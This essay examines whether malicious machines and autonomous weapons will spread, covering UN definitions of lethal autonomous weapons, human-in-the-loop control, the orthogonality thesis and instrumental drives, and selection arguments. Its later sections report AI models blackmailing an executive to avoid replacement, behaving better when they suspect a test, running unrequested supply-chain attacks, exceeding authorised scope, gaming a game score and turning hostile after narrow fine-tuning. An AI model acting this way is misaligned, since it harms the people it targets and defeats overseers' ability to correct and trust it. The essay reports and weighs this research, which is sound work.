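# Will malicious machines and autonomous weapons spread alongside useful robots?

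## What counts as a malicious machine, and what counts as an autonomous weapon?

Robots and AI programs are getting cheaper, more capable and more common. Some writers conclude that harmful ones must multiply along with the useful ones. They expect that an intelligent machine will sooner or later turn out evil, and that weapons that choose their own targets will spread with the robots that deliver parcels and inspect pipelines. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015) argued a version of this in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, writing that once AI systems are widespread, no one can do much about people who build them to do harm or later turn them to it.

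The prediction that malicious machines will spread combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that such machines will exist. A single example proves this, and if software counts, computer viruses proved it decades ago. The second is that they will become common, which depends on cost, know-how and access to parts. The third is that they will do harm on a scale that matters, which depends as much on the defences as on the machines. Yampolskiy quotes the futurist Thomas Frey, who thought one "deranged psycho-bot" could easily be a thousand times as destructive as a suicide bomber. Frey's claim is about scale, so proving that somebody will build such a robot would not support it.

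A malicious machine is one that does serious harm because someone built or directed it to, or because it pursues harmful aims of its own. Proliferation means the spread of a weapon or capability to more holders, whether states or non-state armed groups (organised armed bodies outside government, such as rebel forces). It does not include an army doubling its own stock of drones.

### Four routes to a harmful machine

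Yampolskiy sorts dangerous AI by whether the danger enters before or after deployment and by whether its cause is a deliberate act, a mistake, the environment, or changes the system makes to itself. This gives eight categories. Some cover accidents, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory, which can hurt people without any malice. That leaves four categories of machines that deserve to be called malicious.

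Someone can build a machine to do harm, as with viruses and spyware, or a user can turn a useful machine to harm. Yampolskiy expected off-the-shelf AI that needed only a goal from its owner, and AI agents (models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little supervision) now come close to that. Physical robots can be abused in the same way if they are dual use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagine an insurgent who disables a self-driving car's crash-avoidance system and sends the car into the gates of a military base. They would say that the insurgent uses the car *as* an autonomous weapon, but that it remains a car. If it became a weapon by definition, rules written for weapons could also apply to ordinary traffic.

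A third route is hijacking, in which an outsider takes control of somebody else's machine. Yampolskiy's example is a system for curing cancer in which a hacker flips one sign in the function that the software maximises, so that it tries to cause as many cases as possible. He groups hijacking with misuse by the owner because both are deliberate acts after deployment. Separating them is useful, though, because an owner who misuses a machine is the culprit, while the owner of a hijacked one is a victim who wants better security.

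Finally, a system can itself acquire harmful aims, through its training or through later changes to its own workings. This is a severe form of misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. Yampolskiy thought the film scenario, in which a robot becomes self-aware and rebels, was probably the least likely path. He considered deliberate malevolent design the most dangerous, because a designer who wants to do harm can also build in every other fault. He based this ranking on argument, without a count of incidents.

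### Artificial evil

Philosophers have traditionally divided evil into moral evil, which people do, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and disease. In 2001 Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed another kind, artificial evil, for harm caused by the actions of autonomous programs. Such harm fits neither category well, because people built the program but perhaps nobody chose or foresaw the particular act. On their account, a program can do evil without feeling or intending anything. Yampolskiy borrows the phrase but applies it only to AI whose makers want it to be malevolent, so the malice he describes is human.

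An autonomous weapon that kills civilians through a sensor error might count as artificial evil in Floridi and Sanders's sense, but it would not be malicious in the moral sense, because malice requires intent. Lundgren and Wood argue that agency, in the sense that matters to ethics and to courts, includes the ability to take responsibility for genuine choices, and that only machines in science fiction would have it. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) also treats today's autonomous weapons as tools, because their operators still give an order, even if only by switching the weapon on.

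Any malice lies with whoever orders the attack. A naval gun that shoots down a missile heading for its ship is autonomous, but nobody involved in the ship's defence need be malicious. A drone that a person steers into a crowd by remote control is used maliciously, but it isn't autonomous.

### The definition of an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Governments have argued over such definitions for more than a decade. The wording matters because no weapon qualifies under a demanding enough definition. Britain's defence ministry once said that a system had to understand "higher-level intent and direction" to count as autonomous, then announced that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry shaped the definition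 to fit the announcement. The US definition, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains, depends instead on the human operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, however simple or advanced the machinery.

The wording with the broadest diplomatic backing comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 states parties decide by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent three years on what the UN calls lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The Group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, speaking at a preparatory meeting for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

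The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Sensors and software therefore count as part of the weapon, and a robot with no weapon does not qualify, however well it recognises people. Identifying means detecting something and recognising it as a possible target, which may involve only matching a signal to a stored profile. Selecting means choosing that object over others, and engaging means using force against it. A system can meet this definition even if a person launched it and is watching it, as long as it does not need that person for these steps.

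The law professor Aurel Sari, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), calls selection the core of the definition because it separates autonomous weapons from software that only advises commanders and from munitions that fly to a target somebody has already chosen. He would drop "identify", which the Group removed in May 2025 and restored that December. If the definition joins three verbs with "and", a government could give a person a nominal part in one of the three tasks and then claim that its weapon falls outside the category.

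Under the draft, a system also stays in the category when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. Without this rule, almost no system would qualify, since somebody always decides in advance what the weapon should look for. That decision still leaves much open. Sari explains in a Lieber Institute article that a commander may correctly judge that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets and still not know whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

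The adopted report kept this structure, with some consequential edits. As Lundgren and Wood quote the final text, LAWS are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", do so "in a way that results in loss of life", and need no intervention by "a human being operating the system". The December text mentioned loss of life only in a side provision, which kept a weapon in the category even if somebody could use it merely to injure people or destroy objects. Moving loss of life into the main sentence seems to narrow the definition. It might allow a government to argue that a radar-hunting weapon is aimed at equipment and so is not lethal. In a United Nations transcript, one delegation wanted the word "lethal" removed from the whole text, arguing that the law of war also protects people from injury and protects objects.

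In den Bosch tried to close the gap shortly before adoption. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said for the record that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, and that neither a system's purpose nor its primary function matters. The Group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose. If later negotiators accept his reading, the definition will still cover the radar hunter. Lundgren and Wood, by contrast, object that the adopted text is far too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground, so a system that only ever shoots at objects may still qualify.

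The rule about target parameters also changed. It now distinguishes between a class of targets, within which the machine chooses, and a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A system that chooses within a class is still an autonomous weapon, but on the natural reading of the chair's explanation, one sent against such a specific group is not. The chair called the whole paragraph a working characterisation, and Turkey stated for the record that it was descriptive and left future understandings open.

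### Six cases

Landmines are hard to classify. Nobody intervenes once a mine is in the ground, and the soldier who laid it does not know whom it will kill. Lundgren and Wood list landmines among the old weapons that a broad definition would include. It is debatable whether a pressure plate "identifies" anything, since it responds to weight and cannot tell a soldier from a child. But the GGE text sets no minimum level of sophistication, so a landmine probably qualifies under a literal reading. The December draft allowed for certain types of system to be excluded later, and mines already have their own rules under the convention.

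A ship's close-in defence gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, qualifies more clearly. It selects and engages targets by itself, and although a sailor may supervise it, *Warfare* notes that a human's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". It usually targets missiles, which have nobody aboard, but it can also hit a crewed aircraft, and on in den Bosch's reading that capability is enough for it to qualify. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* lists existing defensive systems among the controversial questions in the talks.

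A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if its pilot finds the target and decides to fire. This is true even if an autopilot flies the whole route, because the definition concerns targeting, not navigation.

A drone with terminal guidance normally falls outside the definition too, because a person picks the target and the software only steers the drone through the last stretch. Some older American munitions are harder to classify. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes a missile designed to carry six submunitions to a group of armoured vehicles selected by human operators, where each submunition would search for a vehicle to attack. The "specific group of targets" clause seems to exclude that weapon, even though software determines which crews are killed. If a drone loses its assigned vehicle and goes after another that its software found, the drone has selected a target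 and the exemption no longer applies.

A loitering munition is an explosive drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target chosen by a person or by its software. It meets the definition of an autonomous weapon when the software chooses. Israel's Harpy is the standard example, and Sari describes how it works in a Lieber Institute article. Operators can launch it towards an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a confirmed match. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack.

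The last case is an AI agent that attacks computers. It may find vulnerable machines, choose among them and break in without anyone approving each step, much as an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. It ordinarily doesn't count as an autonomous weapon, because the CCW deals with conventional weapons and the adopted wording requires loss of life. Lundgren and Wood object to definitions limited to physical force, because cyber-attacks and jamming have become central to war. But they also recognize that a broader definition would put a propaganda chatbot that picks out users and posts messages at them in the same category as a missile-armed drone. An agent able to cut the power to a hospital would be a borderline case. Otherwise, hostile AI software is a malicious machine, whichever of the four routes it arose by, but not an autonomous weapon.

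### In, on and out of the loop

Human control is a person's ability to decide on, limit or stop an attack. Military writers grade it by the person's place in a loop that runs from finding a target to striking it. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a definition of a human *on* the loop, in which the weapon selects targets and delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human *out* of the loop, the weapon does both without any human input or interaction.

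The labels are less firm than they sound. *Warfare* classes a self-aiming rifle that fires only at a human-selected target as on the loop, but the rifle would not belong there under DiNapoli's definition. The same entry considers a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving in its zone but that its commander can switch off. It classes the gun as out of the loop and calls the difference one of degree. In practice, a good deal depends on whether the supervisor has the time and information to object, since an override button is of little use to someone with two seconds and a blurred picture.

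Sari and the International Committee of the Red Cross also disagree about when a person has to exercise judgement. According to Sari's Lieber Institute article, the committee treats activation as the start of the attack, so users must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the system might make will be lawful. This is why the committee wants tight limits on area, duration and types of target. Sari replies that at activation there is no particular target to check yet. People can decide beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, stock the Harpy's library and set how close a match must be, but the weapon gathers the information, tests the match and selects a particular emitter. He argues that if people had to make every legal determination before launch, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, though the committee does not draw that conclusion.

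The same hardware can move between these modes because human approval is often just a step in a program. A drone whose software already recognises vehicles might mark a candidate and wait for the operator to say yes. A programmer can put the human on the loop by replacing the wait with a countdown during which the operator may object, or out of the loop by removing both the countdown and the override. The airframe, camera, processor and warhead stay the same. Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that the human check in military robots was not a technical limitation and that the robots' owners could remove it at any time. The switch can also happen in flight. Lundgren and Wood describe overseers who send out missile-armed drones to reconnoitre and then change them to a strike mode once they find the enemy. Removing the person doesn't ensure that the software will choose well, and an autonomous weapon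 with poor recognition will hit the wrong things.

This makes autonomous weapons hard for outsiders to count. Wreckage may show what a drone carried without showing whether anyone approved its last attack, and Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a given strike. Defining autonomous weapons by capability also becomes harder. In den Bosch's reading plainly covers a drone that has an autonomous mode but is flying under remote control. It does not settle the status of a drone that would need a software update first, even though an update may take minutes.

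## Does greater intelligence make machines evil?

Yampolskiy thought a machine was least likely to become malicious by gaining consciousness and rebelling. Other writers believe that intelligence itself tends to bring machines into conflict with people. If they are right, every advance in AI adds to the number of malicious machines, even if nobody builds or misuses one on purpose.

### Turing's prediction

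The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, trace the idea of a machine takeover to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the world and its inhabitants. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up Butler's theme on BBC radio in 1951. He argued that if machines could think, they would soon outstrip human thought, because they would never die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control."

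Turing's conclusion assumes, without saying so, that whoever thinks best ends up in charge. Thinking well helps people gain power, but they also need the means to act and some wish to rule, and the best physicists rarely govern countries. In another broadcast that year, Turing said that people might keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, though he thought we would still feel humbled. Scholars disagree about how much he was joking, and some read the passage as satire aimed at intellectuals who feared for their own position. In any case, he predicted a loss of control and said nothing about cruelty.

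### Goals and intelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that people who expect clever robots to depose their masters confuse ability with desire. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He thinks these people are projecting the psychology of ambitious men onto software.

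Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, quotes Pinker and replies that no serious expert is worried about an *evil* machine. Builders destroy ant colonies when they put up a suburb, without hating ants, and a heat-seeking missile needs no emotions to hit its target. If Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't supply a wish to dominate, machines could still do harm without malice, and optimists can't count on intelligence to make them kind.

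The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this a general claim in 2012. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version because he thinks the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that aims to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and one whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down can't function at all. Apart from such cases, he claims, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

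Armstrong's argument starts from the fact that designers can attach a reward to any goal they can measure. In theory, a good enough learning method will then pursue whatever earns the reward. The ideal method, a mathematical construct called AIXI, would need more computing power than any real machine could have, so Armstrong imagines asking an AIXI-like designer to build an ordinary machine that pursues some goal G. If the designer would succeed, such a machine is possible. Anyone who denies the thesis for G must therefore claim that the designer would fail, that a determined human society would fail after a million years of trying, and that no training or evolution could ever produce a capable agent with that goal. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

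He relies on the variety of human motives to make his case about the machines people might actually build. Humanity includes saints, firefighters and serial killers, and he thinks if people can build a human-level AI at all, they can probably build one with any goal that some person has had. He says this makes the thesis more likely but doesn't prove it.

If the thesis is true, a sufficiently intelligent machine doesn't have to be evil or good, because a brilliant machine could have either vicious or harmless goals. But the thesis concerns only what is possible, so we can't use it to predict how often engineers will produce either kind. Nearly every clever machine could still turn out harmful because of the way people train it or the pressures of the market.

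### Would smarter machines be more moral?

Several philosophers think reason leads towards morality. Armstrong cites Alan Gewirth, who argued that any agent contradicts itself if it doesn't respect the freedom and well-being of other agents. Peter Singer has described how people gradually extended their concern from family and tribe to other nations and races. If better reasoning caused that expansion, a machine that reasons better than we do might extend its concern even further.

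In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023) identifies three premises required for the hope that more intelligent machines will be more moral: moral truths exist that reason can discover, those truths are good for humans when machines apply them, and machines that know the truths act on them. He thinks each premise might be correct but that betting humanity's future on all three would be foolish.

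The premise about what is good for humans is less obvious than it sounds. A machine might conclude that utilitarianism is true and that it should maximise the total pleasure of all sentient beings. That goal could be bad for humans, because we use a lot of space and energy, and digital minds could enjoy more pleasure with the same resources. A machine that followed Kant might refuse to lie to us or kill us, yet recognise no duty to help us flourish. Even a machine that knew the right thing to do might not do it, since people often know what is right and do something else.

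Armstrong lists scientists of great ability with very different morals. Charles Darwin was humane, while Armstrong counts Shirō Ishii among the few whose behaviour was genuinely evil. One brilliant and wicked person is enough to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness. But a handful of famous scientists is too small a sample to measure the correlation between intelligence and decency, and scientists share a human upbringing and biology that machines lack.

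### The off switch

A machine might do harm even without a bad goal. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions. It would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro (2016) gave the core of the reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*: a robot can't play chess while it is off, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on.

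Bostrom developed this into the idea of convergent instrumental goals. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal, and some instrumental goals help achieve nearly any other. Whether an agent wants to cure cancer or make paperclips, it will usually do better if it survives, keeps its present goal, and has more money, computing power and influence. So machines with very different final goals might come into conflict with people over the same things.

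In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the Hollywood idea of spontaneous machine evil "just silly", then explains why a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee might still disable its off switch. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody will switch the robot off before it returns, and nothing else can go wrong. Disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 90% to 100%, so the robot will do it if it ranks actions only by their chance of getting the coffee.

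This conclusion relies on several assumptions, each of which critics have disputed. The robot must pursue its goal across a wide range of situations, understand that it has an off switch, and be able to interfere with the switch. It must also give no weight to reasons against interfering, such as its owner's wishes.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves its makers defined. More computing power lets the program look further ahead on the board, but it will never find a move that protects its power supply. Maarten Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* makes a similar point from experience. Engineers have improved chess computers for decades, and programs that beat every grandmaster are no harder to control than the old ones. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*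 (2026), Boudry adds that the argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

The chess case shows that intelligence in a narrow domain doesn't produce self-protection, but it is less reassuring about AI agents. An agent that can read email, run programs and edit files has an enormous range of possible actions, and some of them affect whether it keeps running. It may never take those actions, but its search space doesn't exclude them by definition, as a chess program's does.

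Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, disputes the assumption that a machine would follow one goal rigidly. He thinks the frightening scenarios assume an AI built from explicit logical statements, with a module that calculates how well each action serves a stated goal. Such a machine would continue with a plan even after its makers explained that the plan resulted from a design error. Loosemore finds this incoherent, since a truly intelligent system would know that its reasoning can fail. He expects general intelligence to come instead from networks in which many weak constraints act at once and no single goal statement can cause disaster. He wrote that there were no working human-level systems of the logical kind, while the world's roughly seven billion people were systems of the weak-constraint kind.

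Loosemore was right that the leading AI systems would not be logic engines with a goal written in one place. Today's language models are neural networks, and nobody can point to a line of code that holds their aims. But the seven billion people he uses as examples of flexible minds include many who lied, stole or killed to stay in power, so a flexible mind can still treat other people as obstacles.

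Russell proposes that a robot should instead try to satisfy human values while remaining uncertain about what they are. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of a good outcome, valued at 10 points, and a 40% chance of a bad one, valued at −10. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it shuts itself down, the value is 0. If it leaves its off switch working and its owner stops it exactly when the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. So the robot does best by leaving the switch working.

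The result depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner stops good and bad plans alike half the time, leaving the switch alone is worth only 1, and the robot does better by ignoring the owner. The result also depends on the robot's uncertainty, because a robot that was certain its plan was good would gain nothing by its own estimate from letting anyone stop it. Nobody yet knows how to give a real system exactly this kind of uncertainty. Still, the example shows that having a goal isn't enough to make a robot protect itself, which also depends on what the goal is and what the robot believes about the people at the switch.

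In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Agar (2016) thinks Bostrom conflates two claims. The first is that we could do little to stop a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds) if it formed the goal of wiping us out. The second is that progress in AI is *likely* to produce a superintelligence with that goal. Stories about a cunning machine outwitting its guards support only the first. Agar expected machines to gain the ability to act in the world gradually, which would give engineers time to make it safe. His example was Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, which could name Christchurch as a city in New Zealand but could not plan a trip there. AI agents have since gained much of that ability, so engineers now have early cases to learn from. Whether they are learning fast enough is partly an empirical question.

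### Competition and selfish machines

Hendrycks thinks that harmful traits will spread even if most developers try to prevent them. He relies on three conditions for natural selection, which he takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later generations must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems plausibly meet all three. Companies offer different models, build new ones from the code, data and designs of old ones, and drop those that customers don't want.

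Hendrycks next argues that selection tends to favour selfishness. Lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. The lion need not intend to spread its genes, and Hendrycks likewise calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. He imagines some companies telling their AI "don't break the law" and less scrupulous ones telling theirs "don't get caught breaking the law". The second instruction leaves more options, so agents that follow it will generally earn more and competitors will copy them. Deception and the pursuit of power could spread in the same way.

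Animals sometimes help one another, but Hendrycks expects that the usual reasons they do so won't hold between machines and people. Reciprocity lasts only while each side has something to offer, and people might have little to offer a far more capable machine. Selection can favour helping relatives, but machines are much more closely related to each other than to people. Cooperative groups can outcompete selfish ones, but a group of machines might do better without human members.

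Selection spreads whichever trait people or circumstances reward. Suppose that half of all AI agents are scrupulous and half are not, and that companies copy the unscrupulous ones 1.2 times as often. The unscrupulous share rises from 50% to about 55% after one generation and to about 86% after ten. If customers instead copied the scrupulous agents 1.2 times as often, the scrupulous share would rise to about 86% over the same ten generations.

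The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematical description of evolution, makes this point exactly. In its usual form it is

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a trait, such as willingness to break rules, w is the number of copies or successors an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The covariance is positive if rule-breakers leave more successors and negative if they leave fewer. The last term covers changes between a system and its successor, including those from retraining. We can use Lewontin's conditions to determine that selection is happening, but not whether the trait will increase.

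In their reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders spent centuries choosing which dogs would have puppies, and many breeds became meek and obedient because an aggressive dog was likely to die without offspring. Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks begins with a broad definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which no intelligent agent decides who reproduces. GPT-5 came about because people decided what to build, test and sell, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and made slightly different copies of itself.

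The development of AI differs from natural selection in other ways. Engineers usually have some idea what a change will do, whereas mutations arise without foresight. Animals inherit mainly from their parents, but AI companies borrow from competitors across the industry. A new model may also come from a complete redesign rather than many small modifications. These differences weaken the analogy, but human control of reproduction matters most because it lets people select against the traits Hendrycks fears.

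A domesticated machine isn't necessarily safe. Boudry and Friederich note that an army could select its AI systems for lethality, much as some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness. A company might also buy an agent that cheats other people on its behalf. In both cases the harm comes from what the owners want, so the risk depends on how many people want such machines and can get them.

A selfish machine that understood how developers were choosing among models could also deceive them by behaving well until its release. Boudry and Friederich reply that this explanation is close to circular, since the machine must already be selfish before it has a reason to hide. That is a good objection to the claim that selection produced the selfishness. It is less reassuring if an accident of training can produce harmful aims, because a capable system might then conceal them even if it had no evolutionary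 history.

In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels revived the evolutionary argument in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think the domestication analogy is too comforting. Farmers bred cows for milk and maize for bigger cobs, which left both as easy to control as before, but developers breed AI for intelligence, the trait that lets people control animals and plants. Thousands of users can also copy and modify openly released models, and some will want models that evade filters or attack computers.

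Boudry answers that selection by many people with different tastes is still breeding. Thousands of people bred dogs without a central plan, and they produced poodles as well as guard dogs. He also doubts that current research is drifting towards an ecosystem. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites its own coding agents, keeps the versions that do well on coding tests, but people chose the tests. By contrast, the programs in an experiment called Tierra competed freely for memory and processing time inside a sealed computer, and they evolved parasites and deception.

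The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems which copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be a grave danger. Boudry thinks somebody will probably release such systems eventually, by accident or on purpose, but he expects defenders to contain the damage. The Hungarian research network HUN-REN reports that Müller and his colleagues want people to keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction. The two sides still disagree about how near the danger is.

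### Broad hostility from narrow training

Training can produce unwanted behaviour without any struggle for survival. Hendrycks describes an AI that researchers trained to score points in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle endlessly through the same three targets, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and never finished the race. This behaviour came from maximising the score, which the designers had wrongly equated with racing well, rather than from any hostile aim.

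In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or the future of humanity. When the researchers then asked the model open questions on ordinary subjects, some of its answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, dangerous advice or praise for Nazi leaders.

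On eight questions the researchers had selected, the retrained model gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. On a wider set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. In a control condition, the training examples contained the same faulty code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class, and the broad hostility did not appear. The bad code alone therefore could not explain the change, and the model seems to have learned something from the apparent dishonesty of giving it to a user who didn't know it was faulty.

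Edward Turner and colleagues soon found the same effect in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, as they reported in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Some of their models gave hostile answers up to 40% of the time. The effect also appeared in models that are tiny by current standards, with only half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). At OpenAI, Miles Wang and colleagues traced much of the effect to an internal pattern that also became active when a model processed the speech of morally dubious characters. They could largely reverse the effect with a few hundred harmless training examples.

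This suggests that a developer who carelessly teaches a model one dishonest habit could get a model that misbehaves more widely. But it gives little support to the idea that intelligence is the cause, because the researchers didn't make GPT-4o any smarter, and very small models showed the same effect. Most of the hostile answers were also only text, and a model that calls for human slavery in one reply may be helpful in the next. Testing whether models will act on harmful reasoning requires giving them tasks in which they can take actions.

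### Blackmail in a simulated office

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published such a test in June 2025 under the title *Agentic Misalignment*. Its researchers placed each of 16 models from several companies in a fictional firm and gave it control of an email account. In the best-known scenario, the model had an assigned goal, such as promoting American industry. It learned from the firm's email that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair.

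Many of the models threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers hadn't told any model to protect itself or to use blackmail. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals from similar scenarios, the models stopped doing harm. Explicit orders not to endanger people or exploit personal information reduced the blackmail but didn't end it.

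This looks much like Omohundro's chess robot. The models had a goal, discovered that someone was about to stop them from pursuing it, and acted to prevent that. Some wrote out this reasoning before sending the threat.

The scenario was artificial, however. The researchers put the affair, the deadline and the executive's plans in a short run of emails and left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. Boudry argues that apparent deception and blackmail in language models largely reflect their ability to continue a story. The models learned from human writing, in which a character who discovers a rival's secret shortly before being dismissed tends to use it. Boudry cites the AI researcher Séb Krier, who says that a model in a rogue-AI scenario will produce text that fits a rogue AI, just as it will declare its love in a romance.

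One of Anthropic's own checks complicates this explanation. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation was probably a test. If the model had simply been playing a villain in what it took for fiction, the opposite pattern would seem more likely. This doesn't settle the matter, because what a model writes about its beliefs isn't a reliable record of what drives its behaviour. But it does suggest that a model's good conduct in an obvious test may be a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere.

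The story-telling explanation also does little to lessen the potential harm. A threat sent from a real email account can harm its victim even if the model is imitating a thriller. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case outside tests. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had broken into the computers of real organisations during security evaluations, which made the distinction between simulated and actual misconduct less clear.

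### Does misbehaviour grow with capability?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a result in September 2026 that seems to answer this directly. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated computer environment, without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking requests. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that its victims rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets lay outside the task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

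The newer and more capable model carried out the unrequested attack more than four times as often as the older one. This refutes the claim that each more capable model will behave better than the last. It also shows that a leading developer's training had not reliably taught one of its best models to stay within a task.

Two models from one company can't establish a trend, though, and more runs would only make the rate for each model more precise. Astra and Sol presumably differ in much besides intelligence, including their training data and how strongly training rewarded finishing a task by any means. Any of these could have caused their rates to differ.

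The rates also combine willingness with skill, because the institute counted only completed attacks. Suppose both models attempted the attack in 30% of runs, but Astra nearly always succeeded while Sol succeeded about one time in five. This would produce roughly the published figures even though the models were equally inclined to misbehave. Whether the newer model is worse behaved or just more competent doesn't matter to the victim, but it is crucial to the question of whether intelligence corrupts a machine's aims. A better study would count attempts as well as successes and compare many models from several developers, ideally including pairs that differ in capability but received the same safety training.

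Some broader evidence suggests that newer models behave better. Boudry quotes the policy analyst Will Rinehart, who argues that successive models have scored better on alignment tests because the pressure to release them also gives companies a reason to make them well behaved. But models may also be getting better at recognising tests, and Claude Opus 4's behaviour in the blackmail study shows how much that could distort the scores. Misbehaviour could also become rarer but more dangerous, since a strong agent that ignores its instructions once a year may do more damage than a weak one that ignores them every day.

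OpenAI soon faced a related problem with Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved the model's planned October public release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its operators had authorised. This fits the account of AI as a domesticated product, in which the breeder rejects an animal that won't obey. It is also slight evidence against the view that competition always overrides caution, since OpenAI gave up a release in a fast-moving market. But the company could reject the model only because its tests caught the fault, and a model with the same fault that behaved well under observation would have passed.

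## If enough people build robots, is a malicious one certain?

Millions of people will be able to build robots and AI systems, a few of them will want to hurt others, and the tools keep getting cheaper. Sooner or later, one of those few will succeed. This argument from numbers is a simpler reason to expect evil machines than the claim that intelligence makes machines evil. It doesn't depend on that claim, because the malice comes from the builder.

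### Who would build one?

Yampolskiy argues that AI designed to do harm can't be dismissed the way sceptics often dismiss AI's feared side effects, by saying that they depend on the design and may never appear. His taxonomy of deliberate malice before deployment also includes sabotage of an honest project by a programmer, a tester or even a janitor with access. So more people could produce a malicious machine than would set out to build one from scratch.

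Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, argue that systems built to inflict harm could be a much more serious problem than systems with bugs or design mistakes. They list eleven kinds of people and organisations that might want such a system. These include armies, governments, companies out to destroy their competitors, criminals who want a machine to take the risks for them, doomsday cults, and unethical AI safety researchers who need a dangerous system to justify their funding. They say it is important to know how many such people there are, but they don't estimate the number.

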